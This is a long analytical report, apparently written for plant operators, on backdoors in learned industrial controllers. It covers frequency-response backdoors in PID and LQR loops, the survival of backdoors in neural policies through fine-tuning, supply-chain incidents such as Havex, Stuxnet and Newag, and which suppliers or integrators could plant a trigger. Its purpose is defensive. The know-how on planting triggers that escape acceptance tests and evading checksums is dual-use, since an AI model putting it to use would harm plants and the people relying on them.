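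The team tested concealment with Acero, a program that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause a crash. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with LQR. Acero always picks the action that brings the cars closest to a collision at the next moment, but this attack first has to let the gap grow, so finding so few crashes is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. A control engineer would more naturally calculate the gain at each frequency, which is how the attacker finds the peak. PID tuning already includes limits on such peaks. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) describes a related measure, the maximum sensitivity, which textbooks usually advise keeping below about 2.

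### Regularization and robust optimisation

Regularization lowered the peak in three of the four controllers but had no effect on the LQR cruise controller, which had the largest peak. For PID, the method penalizes the three gains directly, so a strong enough penalty pushes them towards zero and the controller stops responding to anything. For LQR, it penalizes quantities in an intermediate step, and the final gains can still produce a sharp peak. The team tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the lowest peak for each controller, but not how well the controller still worked at that setting. The PID results may therefore overstate how far a plant could lower the peak without losing performance.

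The other defence, robust optimisation, is for LQR. It assumes that the true data lie within some distance ε of the recorded data. It then chooses gains that perform well on the recorded data while keeping the peak below a limit γ for every dataset within that distance:

minimise L(K), subject to ‖G‖∞ < γ for every change to the data of size ε or less

L(K) is the ordinary control cost and ‖G‖∞ is the peak gain of the closed loop. The data can be changed in infinitely many ways, but Burbano and colleagues use a theorem from control theory to reduce these to a single condition that standard software can solve.

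With this defence, the peak disappeared for the LQR cruise controller, where regularization had failed, and the frequency response stayed close to that of a clean controller. The team also reports that the attack caused no crashes in several simulations with the defence in place. The guarantee holds only if the designer's ε is at least as large as the attacker's changes, and a larger ε generally makes the controller more conservative. Most plant loops use PID, so they would need a different version of the method.

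### Retuning at the plant

Burbano and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives on-site retuning, but retuning from trusted data should remove it. A PID controller's inputs (the error, its running total and its rate of change) all vary in normal operation, whereas one input to the earlier two-input policy stayed at zero. The tuning methods in BADControl also calculate the gains directly from the data instead of starting from the old ones.

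Retuning does not remove the backdoor if the plant uses the supplier's recordings, since the same poisoned data would produce the same peak. It may also fail if an engineer adjusts only one gain by judgement. Many plants may not retune at all. Control Station, which sells tuning tools, found in a 2019 survey that only 27% of practitioners tune their PID loops at least once a year. The company benefits from making the problem look large, but even if the true figure were considerably higher, many loops would still have the gains they had at delivery.

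Differences between the plant and the attacker's model also weaken the attack, even without retuning. If the real tank in the textbook example responds 1.5 times as strongly as the model, then with K = 100 the peak moves from a frequency of 10 to about 12.2 and rises slightly. A signal at the attacker's original frequency now grows by a factor of only 2.9. The loop still has a dangerous peak, but an attacker who knows nothing about the plant would miss most of the amplification. A neighbouring loop that oscillates near the new frequency could also excite the peak with no attacker involved.

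An attacker also seems to have few opportunities to poison the data used to tune a plant's controllers. An engineer who tunes by step response uses no outside recordings, so this attacker has nothing to poison. The attack is more plausible where software designs controllers from pooled recordings. Burbano and colleagues expect it to work in industrial automation as well as in cars, and they say the trigger in a closed environment would have to act on internal sensor measurements, but they tested neither claim.

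### Why a neural policy is harder to check

For a linear loop, one formula gives the gain at every frequency, and a laptop can check thousands of frequencies in under a second. The check is only as accurate as the process model it uses, so a plant should build that model from its own measurements. Linear formulas also leave out the limits on how far a real valve can move.

Some PID installations need several checks. Gain scheduling, for example, uses a separate set of gains for each operating region. A bad set for a region the plant seldom enters would stay inactive through months of normal operation, much like a backdoor in a neural network, and retuning in the usual region would not change it. Modern PID blocks also contain filters, switching logic and automatic tuning, which retuning the three gains doesn't replace.

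A neural policy has no single frequency response, because its reaction to a signal depends on the signal's size and on all the other readings. An engineer can check a linear approximation of the network at one operating point, but a ReLU unit that is off at that point adds nothing to the approximation, even if it dominates the output when the trigger occurs. Testing every input is impractical because ten values for each of the column policy's 20 readings give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3 million years to test at a million per second. Fine-tuning also starts from the supplier's weights instead of recalculating the policy from scratch.

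For a single loop, a plant may lose little by keeping PID. Hägglund and Guzmán cite a comparison on 124 simulated processes in which far more complex linear controllers never reduced the control error by more than 50% relative to PID. Both are long-standing advocates of PID, and the comparison covers only linear processes. But conventional automation had failed at Yokkaichi, so PID is not always an option.

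### Small neural controllers in plants and buildings

No published study seems to have planted a backdoor in a small neural controller for a process plant or building and then measured whether it survived fine-tuning. The closest result comes from Ma and colleagues, whose small Pendulum policy kept part of its backdoor after fine-tuning, but a pendulum is much simpler and faster than a distillation column. Younesi and colleagues put a hidden network in a robot controller but did not fine-tune the controller.

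Kim, Kim and Euom did use industrial data in *Embedding Semantic Backdoors into Anomaly Detection Models in Industrial Control Systems*. They trained a small network on recordings from a water-treatment testbed and made it accept certain physically inconsistent readings as normal, and they report a high attack success rate. The network raises alarms and does not move valves, so the result isn't evidence of how a backdoor in a controller would fare. It does suggest that a plant shouldn't buy a controller and the anomaly detector that monitors it from the same supplier.

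Other security research on process, building and grid controllers has mostly assumed that the controller is sound. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) argues that attackers will find it hard to alter a trained policy, partly because operators often keep a secure copy. That copy doesn't help if the supplier delivered the policy with a backdoor, because the copy would contain the backdoor too.

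*Cyberattack Detection and Handling for Neural Network-Approximated Economic Model Predictive Control* (Abou Halloun and Durand, 2024) studies attacks during operation on neural networks that imitate a predictive controller. Part of its approach could also help against a planted backdoor. It calculates which states the process could reach after a proposed control action, regardless of how the controller chose that action. An independent computer could therefore block a dangerous valve movement without anyone inspecting the network, provided the process model is accurate.

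*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attacked a trained building energy-management policy in the CityLearn simulator by altering its inputs. Untargeted attacks changed the policy's action for nearly every observation but had relatively small effects on power consumption. Buildings store heat and can tolerate many wrong decisions, so a test of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning should measure the extra energy use or discomfort that remains afterward. CityLearn would be a reasonable simulator for this test because a researcher could plant the backdoor in a policy for one simulated building and fine-tune that policy for another.

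## Supplier and contractor compromises in industrial automation

The backdoor experiments assume that someone can alter a controller, or the software around it, before the plant uses it. Four incidents since 2009 show how outsiders gained that kind of access in industrial automation, or how a supplier allegedly used its own. They are evidence about who had access and how long the changes went unnoticed, but all four involve conventional software, so they don't show whether a backdoor in a trained policy would survive fine-tuning.

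### Havex: altered installers on suppliers' websites

Between June 2013 and April 2014, attackers replaced installers on the websites of three European suppliers. The altered installers set up the supplier's software as usual but also installed Havex, which gave the attackers remote access to the customer's computer. Official notices did not publicly name the suppliers. Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* named them in October 2014 so that more of the affected customers would find out.

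| Supplier | Software with the altered installer | Time on the website |
|---|---|---|
| MESA Imaging, Switzerland | Driver for industrial cameras that measure distance | At least six weeks in June and July 2013 |
| eWON, Belgium | Remote-maintenance software | About ten days in January 2014 |
| MB Connect Line, Germany | Utility programs from a maker of industrial routers | 16 to 23 April 2014 |

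The dates for MB Connect Line come from MB Connect Line itself. Symantec, which estimated the other two periods, put the MB Connect Line period at about ten days in its report *Dragonfly*.

The attackers apparently needed no help from inside the suppliers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) alleges that they broke into the website of an automation company outside the United States in August 2012 and obtained the administrator's password. In November they downloaded the company's driver software. Versions containing Havex were available to customers at some point in 2013 and 2014, and one of them ended up on a control-system device at a US power plant. The indictment does not name the company. It accuses three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service. These are prosecutors' allegations, not court findings.

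If the dates are right, the attackers had the genuine software for at least seven weeks before customers could download an altered copy. That would be ample time to tamper with a pretrained controller, since InfrectroRL edits a finished policy in minutes. A supplier that offered its model for download would face the same risk, as would every site that installed it.

Havex contacted the attackers' servers once the customer had installed it, and the attackers could then send it further components. It had no trigger, so it is a poor model for the restricted attacker in the distillation-column example, who cannot send commands after delivery. In the eWON case, the altered installer could, under some conditions, compromise the customer's login to eWON's remote-maintenance service. An attacker with that login might get around the restriction by using the service to reach the equipment months later,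 and could perhaps replace a controller that the plant had already tested.

No one seems to have used Havex to damage equipment. One component collected details of control equipment through OPC, a standard that lets Windows programs exchange data with such equipment. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, found nothing in the analysed versions that could control or change the equipment (*ICS Focused Malware*, 2014). In its tests, however, the component sometimes crashed several common OPC programs. The indictment counts more than 17,000 infected devices worldwide, but it is unclear how many were infected through suppliers, because the attackers also used other methods such as deceptive emails. Customers had downloaded 250 copies of the eWON software by the time the company noticed.

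eWON found the problem itself, soon after the attack began, and published an incident report the same month. The MESA Imaging installer took much longer to come to light. F-Secure, a Finnish security company, had followed Havex for about a year and noticed the altered installers in the spring of 2014. Daavid (2014), in *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems*, described them on 23 June. ICS-CERT's *ICS Focused Malware (Update A)* (2014) dates the first public US alert to 25 June. Daavid wrote that the infected installer left the user with a working system, which would explain why customers had no reason to complain. High clean performance protects a backdoored policy in the same way.

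ICS-CERT advised suppliers to sign their software digitally and to compare the files on their public servers with the originals. Either check would probably have exposed the altered installers, and both would work equally well for a file of weights. Most of the 16 antivirus products that ICS-CERT tested recognised Havex, but they would not detect a policy with a few altered weights because they look for known malicious programs.

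### Stuxnet: the first infected companies

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It was designed to alter the code on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run machinery. Its target was most likely the PLCs driving Iran's uranium centrifuges. SecurityWeek attributes it to the United States and Israel. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*, it drove the motors to very high and very low speeds while the operators' displays showed normal operation.

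Stuxnet sabotaged only equipment with a particular configuration. Liam O Murchu of Symantec told the Iran Times that the worm looked for a certain number of frequency converters, which set the speed of motors, each controlling a certain number of motors. It had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, nearly all of which lacked this setup. Of the four incidents, this one most resembles a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

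Stuxnet's route is unusually well documented because each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (February 2011) used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations. Symantec did not name the organisations, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified them from the network names in the logs. The dates below are Symantec's.

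| Company, as Kaspersky identified it | Business | Initial infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation, mainly for steel and power plants | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | 7 July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Design and commissioning of control systems | 19 July 2009 |
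| Probably Kalaye Electric | Development and manufacture of centrifuges | 11 May 2010, on three computers |

The two companies disagree on when Control-Gostar Jahed was infected. Kaspersky dates the infection to 7 July, the same day as Neda's. Kaspersky is also less sure of the fifth name than of the others, because the logs show only "Kala", which could mean a different company under sanctions.

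Four of the five therefore do the work of an integrator, and attackers went back to two of them repeatedly. This is good evidence that the attackers chose automation contractors as their starting point, but the logs are much weaker evidence that a contractor carried the worm into the centrifuge plant. In Kaspersky's logs, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never spread beyond those companies. Symantec describes an infected contractor, willing or unknowing, as one way the worm could have entered the plant, but calls its whole attack scenario "only speculation". According to a more definite analysis quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, the attackers got in through contractors, who had legitimate access to the plant and weaker protection than it did.

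The logs do record the worm spreading from a contractor to an industrial site. On 24 April 2010, it passed from Behpajooh's network to one that Kaspersky thinks belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and from there it spread to thousands of systems within two or three months. The steelworks was probably not the target, but the episode shows that a contractor's infected computers can infect a large plant without anyone intending it.

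Attackers could also get information from contractors. Stuxnet copied details of control projects from the computers it infected, and Kaspersky notes that a firm such as Foolad Technic would hold drawings and plans for many large Iranian plants. Symantec estimates that the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a test installation with matching hardware, and that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. An attacker who had read an integrator's project files would have to guess much less when choosing a trigger for a backdoored controller.

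Digital signatures did not stop Stuxnet. In January 2010, its makers signed one of its drivers with a valid certificate belonging to the chip company Realtek. The issuer revoked the certificate on 16 July, and a day later the security company ESET found another Stuxnet driver, signed with a certificate belonging to a second chip company, JMicron. A signature shows only that the signer had the right key, so the signature check that ICS-CERT recommended after Havex fails if the attacker steals the supplier's key or works for the supplier.

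The earliest known sample of Stuxnet dates from June 2009. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June 2010, almost a year after the infection at Foolad Technic. Seven weeks later, Symantec reported that it could alter PLC code and hide the change. An engineer who checked an infected PLC would have seen the original program. According to the analysis that Schneier quotes, a more complex and stealthier attack routine came years before the familiar one, which analysts discovered comparatively quickly.

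Analysts with a copy of Stuxnet could work out exactly what triggered it, because the condition was written in its code. They could not have done this with a neural policy, because nothing in its file corresponds to "act if there are this many converters". Stuxnet's exposure is therefore no reason to expect that an expert with a copy of a backdoored controller would find its trigger.

### Newag: a dispute about locks in train software

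Some Impuls passenger trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag, began failing after service at independent workshops as far back as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). One of the workshops, SPS, had to pay several thousand zlotys a day in contractual penalties for trains it could not return. RAILTARGET reports that as soon as SPS staff coupled a working train to one stuck in the workshop to tow it, the working train stopped as well. Another Impuls stopped in very similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian Railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

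SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers, who got the trains running again and said arbitrary locks in their computers had stopped the trains from running. According to Railway Technology, SPS and Dragon Sector allege that Newag installed code that disables a train if another company repairs it.

Newag denies this. The Tech Tribune's *Polish Hackers Fix Sabotaged Trains, Face Lawsuits from Railway Giant Newag* reports that the company called the claims slander and part of an illegal "black PR" campaign by competitors, and that it wanted the trains the hackers had repaired taken out of use on safety grounds. While the trains were still in the workshop, Newag had said a "safety system" was blocking them.

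A safety system and a commercial lock could look the same from the driver's cab, because both would stop a train after work that the manufacturer had not approved. The stoppages at two workshops make a careless repair by SPS less likely, but they don't help distinguish a safety system from a lock. The documentation counts somewhat against Newag, since RAILTARGET reports that 20,000 pages of it do not mention such a system. The most useful evidence would be the exact condition in the code that stops the train. A check on who did the work would be much harder to justify on safety grounds than a check on the state of the brakes.

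Newag then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and gross copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, July 2024). The copyright case began on 28 August, with Newag demanding almost six million zlotys, or about €1.4 million. In *Newag admits*, an article for the Polish outlet OKO.press, Woźniak reports that the company conceded that the hackers had not modified the trains' software. If so, it is hard to blame Dragon Sector for the locks, but the concession does not establish what the locks were for.

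If the allegation is true, this is the only one of the four cases in which the supplier inserted the change, without a break-in. A buyer would also be unlikely to test for the alleged condition, because an acceptance test on a new train does not include a repair by a competitor.

A supplier of pretrained controllers could have a similar commercial motive. It might deliver a policy that works worse after somebody else fine-tunes it, so that plants pay the supplier for every adaptation. Poison-then-Hide showed in image models that a buyer's own training can bring out a hidden response. Nobody has shown the same for a control policy, but the plant would have trouble noticing it, since its engineers would probably blame their own fine-tuning.

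The lawsuit against Dragon Sector followed its examination of the software for a paying customer. A plant that asks an outside laboratory to analyze a supplier's policy could face similar claims, so it would be safer to agree on the right to an independent examination before buying.

### A package that imitated a library for Siemens controllers

Programmers who build software on Microsoft's .NET platform often download ready-made packages from a public collection called NuGet. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 6 November 2025) reports that researchers at Socket, a software-security company, found nine malicious packages there. Most had names that suggested database tools, but one, Sharp7Extend, imitated a library that programs use to exchange data with Siemens PLCs.

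The publisher could get malicious code into a supplier's software without breaking into the supplier. The package only had to look useful enough for a programmer to include it in the software they delivered. In a plant, that programmer might work for an integrator writing the link between a new controller and the existing PLCs. TrojanentRL's altered rollout buffer could arrive the same way, inside a package that an honest developer installs to train a policy.

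According to Siemens, the packages seem to matter only for other companies' software that includes them, and Siemens did not know of any such software. When a program uses Sharp7Extend to talk to a PLC through an older Siemens protocol, the package can close the connection at random or make writes to the PLC fail silently. Pandya reports that the random disconnections can occur as soon as the package is installed, but the silent write failures start only after about 30 to 90 minutes, when a short test may already be over. Plant staff would be more likely to blame occasional lost connections on a network cable than on a software library.

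Silent write failures would be a particular problem for a learned controller. Suppose the policy for the distillation column sends a valve position of 60%, but the write fails without an error message and the valve stays at 45%. The log then records 60%, followed by readings taken with the valve at 45%. Fine-tuning on this log would teach the policy the wrong relation between valve position and liquid level, even though nobody had tampered with the weights. Reading the position back from the valve after every command would catch the failure, provided the reading did not pass through the same package.

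Siemens' *On the Malicious NuGet Packages Containing Logic Bombs* (2025) lists when the publisher last updated each package. The date for Sharp7Extend is 14 August 2024, almost 15 months before Socket's report, and the oldest date is 13 May 2023. The incident is weaker evidence than Havex or Stuxnet because no public account identifies a plant that ran the package.

### Time before discovery

The table gives the time from the earliest known date of each change to the first public report. The people who found a change often knew of it before that report, so the delays are rough.

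| Change | Earliest known date | First public report | Delay | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havex, MESA Imaging installer | June 2013 | June 2014 | About a year | Security researchers |
| Havex, eWON installer | January 2014 | January 2014 | A few weeks at most | The supplier |
| Havex, MB Connect Line installers | April 2014 | June 2014 | About ten weeks | Security researchers |
| Stuxnet | June 2009 | June 2010 | About a year | An antivirus company |
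| Alleged locks in Newag trains | 2021 | December 2023 | Two to three years | Hackers working for a workshop |
| Sharp7Extend | August 2024 or earlier | November 2025 | 15 months or more | Security researchers |

Typical delays are probably longer than these, because the table cannot include changes that nobody has found. Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that became public only in April 2026, is an extreme example. SecurityWeek reports that the security company SentinelLabs identified three engineering and simulation programs as possible targets, though it had not yet found the exact files Fast16 was meant to alter. Daze also plants its backdoor by tampering with simulation software, and the Fast16 case makes such an attack more plausible.

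A plant's routine acceptance test did not expose the change in any of the six rows. Outside specialists with many samples to compare made most of the discoveries. For instance, the altered MB Connect Line installer contained a file that the clean one lacked. If a supplier trained a separate policy for each plant, these specialists would have only one sample of each policy and could not make such comparisons. They would have a better chance of finding a change in one released model that many sites share.

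The Newag case came to light without any samples because the trains stood still and cost SPS money every day. A triggered policy could affect the column in many ways without stopping production, so an operator might never have a reason to hire anyone to investigate.

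## Who could insert a backdoor, and at which stage

Havex and Stuxnet reached plants through companies those plants already trusted. An attacker has more such companies to choose from with a pretrained controller than with a camera driver. A supplier might start from someone else's open model, train it in another company's simulator on rented computers, and pass the result to an integrator. The table lists the parties roughly in the order they handle a controller for a plant such as the distillation column. The last column gives the record each party would normally leave, though the plant may never see it.

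| Party | What it can change | When | Adaptation that follows | Record of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of an open model, or someone who uploads a copy | Weights, network definition | Before a supplier or plant downloads the model | Fine-tuning by the supplier, integrator or operator | Version history and checksum on the hosting site |
| Supplier of a simulator or software library | The data a policy learns from, or how training uses them | Whenever somebody trains with the software | On-site adaptation, possibly with the same software | Version numbers, and the source code if it is public |
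| Cloud training provider | Data, software and weights on its machines | During training and storage | Supplier's tests, then on-site adaptation | Access logs, which customers may see only in part |
| Automation vendor | Weights, definition, surrounding software, training tools | Before delivery and with each new release | On-site adaptation at first, perhaps none after an update | Release notes, digital signatures, internal training logs |
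| Specialist AI supplier | Policy, simulator, training data | Before delivery and at each retraining it carries out | On-site adaptation, unless it does that too | Performance report, training logs |
| Integrator | Fine-tuning data, weights, scaling, limits around the policy | Installation and commissioning | Often none | Commissioning documents |
| Remote-maintenance contractor | Any file or setting its login can reach | During operation | None until the next retraining | Session logs, file dates |
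| Operator's own staff | Process records, weights, limits, sensors | Any time after delivery | None until the next retraining | Change requests, access logs |

One company can appear in several rows, as Yokogawa would in the Yokkaichi column. A plant can remove some rows by developing its own controller, but it would probably still use somebody else's simulator, libraries or cloud computers. CISA therefore overstates the benefit when it describes this option as giving complete control over design and implementation.

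On small industrial devices, it may be easier to change the weights unnoticed than the software. In *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices*, Liebl, Lathrop and colleagues (2024) count machine-learning parameters among a device's configuration data, along with network settings and sensor calibration, and add that a device may back up these data in the cloud. If a device checks only the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that runs it, anyone with permission to change settings could replace the weights and the check would still pass. An integrator or maintenance contractor would often have that permission. Someone who could edit the cloud backup could change the weights there, and the device would load them when it restored the backup.

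### Whose backdoor has to persist

A party is upstream of on-site adaptation if someone else trains the controller after that party's last change. An upstream party's backdoor has to survive training that the party doesn't control, on data it may never have seen. A party has last access if nobody trains the controller between that party's last change and the controller's use in the plant. Its backdoor doesn't have to survive fine-tuning, so research on whether backdoors survive it doesn't help assess the risk from that party.

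A small calculation shows how far the two positions can diverge over time. Suppose a plant fine-tunes its controller once a season and each round leaves a fraction p of the backdoor's effect. After n rounds, an upstream party has

pⁿ

of the original effect left. With p = 0.5, about 6% remains after four seasons, and with p = 0.95, about 81%. A contractor who installs a new version each season starts again from 100% every time. The fraction is unlikely to be constant in practice. The plain backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested weakened mostly in the first round, so an upstream attacker who survives the first season may do better than the formula predicts.

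A party listed early in the table may also act at a later stage. A library supplier is upstream when a vendor uses its software to train the original policy. If the plant later fine-tunes with the same library, the supplier's code also runs during the last training step, when a faulty component such as the buffer in TrojanentRL could add the backdoor. The same is true of a simulator that the operator uses for extra training. An operator who wants its own training to protect against every upstream party should therefore use different software for it.

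An update can also move a supplier from upstream of fine-tuning to having last access to the weights. This happens if a new release replaces the plant's fine-tuned weights and goes into service without fine-tuning. A plant could easily have a careful procedure for the first delivery but none for later updates.

An attacker with last access can usually affect only one plant, and few other people could have made the change. An upstream attacker may reach hundreds of sites with a single altered file, and investigators would have to look through several companies to find where the change happened. Anyone with last access could also set the valves wrongly or delete the controller, so a backdoor would appeal mainly to someone who wants the harm to happen after they have left the site, or to look like a fault.

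### The integrator fine-tunes the column's controller

Suppose a supplier trains a policy on simulated distillation columns and ships it in March. An integrator fine-tunes it for two weeks on two years of process records supplied by the plant, sets limits on its outputs and installs it in May. Control-room staff then check its recommendations for six months before it takes direct control.

The supplier, or anyone who tampered with the supplier's file, would insert a backdoor before fine-tuning. It would then have to survive two weeks of training on records from a column the attacker may know nothing about. The integrator has last access, so it could alter the weights after fine-tuning or alter the records it trains on. It knows which readings vary, which limits the DCS enforces and when the acceptance test will take place. It therefore faces few of the restrictions on the outside attacker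 in the earlier column example.

The operator can check both the supplier's and the integrator's work only by testing in May, because a test in March covers only the supplier's file.

If the operator repeats the fine-tuning from the supplier's original file, it should take the records from its own database, because a copy that has passed through the integrator may contain altered records that would reproduce the backdoor. Comparing the operator's version with the integrator's would reveal little. The weights would differ even if the integrator were honest, because training involves random choices, and comparing outputs on ordinary readings would miss a backdoor that is inactive on them. The operator would do better to put its own version into service and keep the integrator's only as a performance benchmark.

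A plant that can repeat the fine-tuning itself may not have needed to hire the integrator for it. A plant without the skills could pay a second company to repeat the work. To insert a backdoor, the two companies would then have to collude, or someone would have to compromise both. However, the second company would be the last to have access unless the plant's own staff checked how its file reached the controller.

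### The operator fine-tunes the column's controller

Suppose the integrator installs the supplier's file in March, connects it to the DCS and leaves. In May, a plant engineer fine-tunes the policy on the plant's records, using a computer on site.

When the plant's own engineer fine-tunes the policy, the supplier and the integrator both act before that step. How much the fine-tuning protects the plant depends on the backdoor and on how much the plant's data differ from the data the policy was trained on. A supplier or integrator that expects the plant to fine-tune could insert a dormant backdoor, like the one in Poison-then-Hide, that the engineer's training would activate.

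The integrator counts as upstream of fine-tuning only if it can no longer reach the controller. If it keeps a remote-maintenance login after March, it can replace the file in June. The plant should close the integrator's accounts before the engineer starts and record a checksum of the fine-tuned file when the engineer finishes. Checking the file against that checksum would reveal any later change to the weights, unless whoever replaced the file could also replace the checksum.

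When a plant fine-tunes a controller in house, its own staff are the last people with access to it. In a small plant, one engineer may extract the records, run the training and install the result. That engineer could insert a backdoor through ordinary training on altered records, and colleagues would have no reason to look for one. Having a second person independently extract the records and install the file would make it harder for one person to tamper with the controller, and would take little extra work. The plant also takes on the risk of ordinary mistakes, which are probably more common than sabotage. A poorly fine-tuned controller can waste steam for months.

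### Opportunity, motive and skill

The table shows which parties have the opportunity to insert a backdoor. It doesn't rank them by how likely they are to do so, since their motives and skills vary at least as much as their opportunities.

An attacker who wants money has easier options than inserting a backdoor into a control policy. *Preventing or Mitigating Adversarial Supply Chain Attacks* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2022) describes how attackers used a flaw in remote-management software from the company Kaseya. Most of the businesses that ran the software used it to manage other companies' computers, so the attackers could install ransomware on a very large number of systems, including those of 800 Coop stores in Sweden, without needing to know anything about shops. Similarly, a criminal with a maintenance contractor's login to a plant would probably lock the plant's computers and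 demand payment instead of spending weeks on a valve policy.

A backdoored controller makes more sense for someone who wants sabotage that looks like a fault, or who wants an option to cause harm later. Governments are the obvious candidates. CISA warns operators that suppliers based abroad may have to follow their own government's directions, even against the customer's interests. The preamble to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a law on the security of digital products, lists another country's undue influence on suppliers as a risk factor. A government could force a supplier under its influence to insert a backdoor. Suppliers may also have commercial motives, as the disputed allegations about Newag's trains suggest.

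A large automation vendor has a strong reason not to insert a backdoor, because it sells to thousands of plants under its own name and could lose many of those customers if one were proven. Someone who uploads a modified copy of an open model under an invented name risks almost nothing but has less opportunity than the vendor. There is no data for estimating which of them is the more likely attacker.

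The skills an attacker needs depend heavily on their place in the supply chain. The INFUSE team first had to measure which parts of a robot model stay stable so that their backdoor would survive the users' fine-tuning. An integrator who is the last to change the controller doesn't need this method, because no later training can weaken the backdoor before the plant uses the controller. The integrator would still need some experience with training policies, and many may have none. An AI supplier's engineers know how to train a policy, but they may not know which combination of readings occurs on a given column or what a harmful valve position would be there.

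According to CISA, collecting operational data in one place creates a risk because attackers can use it to design a more targeted attack on the process. Network diagrams, safety information and control logic stay useful to attackers for years. An attacker would therefore have reason to break into an AI supplier that holds records from 50 plants, even with no interest in its models. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping their data on their own premises, but a supplier who wants to train one controller for many sites will ask them to send it off site.

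### A dishonest supplier, a compromised one and a single insider

A backdoor that arrives in a supplier's file can have at least three origins, and the operator needs different checks for each of them.

If the vendor itself is dishonest, its signature, checksum and performance report will all match the tampered file, and nobody there will help find the backdoor. The plant has to rely on measures it controls, such as independent limits on the valves, retraining with other software, or examination by an outside laboratory.

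If outsiders compromised the supplier, its staff will usually want to help, and it probably has a clean earlier version. A checksum can expose a file altered after release, but not one altered before the supplier calculated the checksum. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds downloaded a trojan in place of a valid update to the company's network-monitoring software. Ludvigsen and colleagues report that only one file in the package was malicious. It stayed inactive for two weeks and erased itself if it seemed to be running on SolarWinds' own machines. The security company FireEye identified it about seven months after it first entered a customer's system. A backdoored policy trained to behave normally in its supplier's simulator would likewise give the supplier's testers little to find.

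A single insider can be hard to identify even if the company is honest and most of its records are genuine, because the insider may have written some of them. If one engineer chose the training data, ran the training and wrote the report, a search of the records could find nothing wrong. Repeating the training with a different engineer would probably remove the backdoor if the insider had edited the finished weights, but not if the insider had altered the simulator or the stored data. A company might also be slower to admit a crime by its own employee than a break-in by strangers.

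If a controller moves the valves wrongly under one rare condition, the plant's operator may be unable to tell whether a manager, a hacker or a disgruntled engineer was responsible, or whether the training went wrong. An operator who suspects a backdoor should therefore keep a copy of the controller and its logs before telling the supplier.

### Standards for suppliers and integrators

IEC 62443 is the main series of international security standards for industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products. Its requirements include protecting the development environment, providing a way to verify the integrity of product files and assessing outside components. Part 2-4 covers integrators and maintenance companies, with requirements on staff background checks, remote access, configuration changes and backups. Both parts are voluntary unless a contract or regulator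 makes them binding.

A weights file could reasonably count as one of the files whose integrity the supplier must protect, and fine-tuning as a configuration change that the integrator must document. But the two parts cover software and control systems in general and set no separate requirements for trained models, so a supplier could follow every step for its program code and treat the weights as mere data. The requirement on outside components is probably the most useful against backdoors, since a supplier that builds on an open model could have to justify its choice.

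### Government guidance on AI in plants

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends that operators agree on roles and responsibilities with the AI manufacturer, the supplier of the control equipment, and any integrator or service provider. Under the guidance, operators should require vendors to explain how AI is built into a product and to describe the models' supply chain, including where the models are hosted. Contracts should let the operator control when AI features are on, and vendors should disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

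The guidance recommends that operators keep an inventory of AI components, logs of their inputs and outputs, and a known good state the plant can return to. It also recommends testing new systems away from production first and validating models in simulation before deployment. A plant that did all this would have a much better chance of noticing that somebody had replaced its controller, or of working out afterwards what a triggered policy had done.

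The guidance warns of poisoned training data in the context of protecting the operator's data, but it does not tell operators to ask how the vendor trained the model. It recommends a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, and notes that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. Such a list would name the training library, if it ships with the product, but not the training data or the person who ran the training. A G7 working group is discussing additional entries for AI. The guidance does not mention model weights. Its continuous validation would include a controller that the plant has just fine-tuned, but it specifies no test to run right after fine-tuning.

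All of it is voluntary. The companies named as contributors are an oil company and several network and security firms. No maker of distributed control systems is among them, although these makers would have to supply much of the information.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers hardware and software sold in the European Union that can connect to a device or network, including most industrial controllers. Its rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, and manufacturers have had to report certain incidents since 11 September 2026. The main security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, products placed on the market before that date fall under those requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them. A controller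 that a plant buys this winter may therefore never have to meet them.

The act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". A weights file contains numbers and no instructions, so it is doubtful whether weights alone are software in this sense. The question matters more for weights published separately than for weights sold inside a controller, where the whole product has to be secure.

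Publishers of open models are mostly outside the act for another reason. It doesn't treat free and open-source software as a commercial product if its makers earn nothing from it, and merely hosting files on an open repository doesn't make the host a seller. Instead, the company that builds the free component into its own product must exercise due diligence. The European Union suggests checking for the CE mark (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules), the history of security updates and public lists of known vulnerabilities, or carrying out additional security tests. Of these, only the tests might reveal a backdoor that nobody has discovered, and the act lets the manufacturer decide how much to test based on its own view of the risk.

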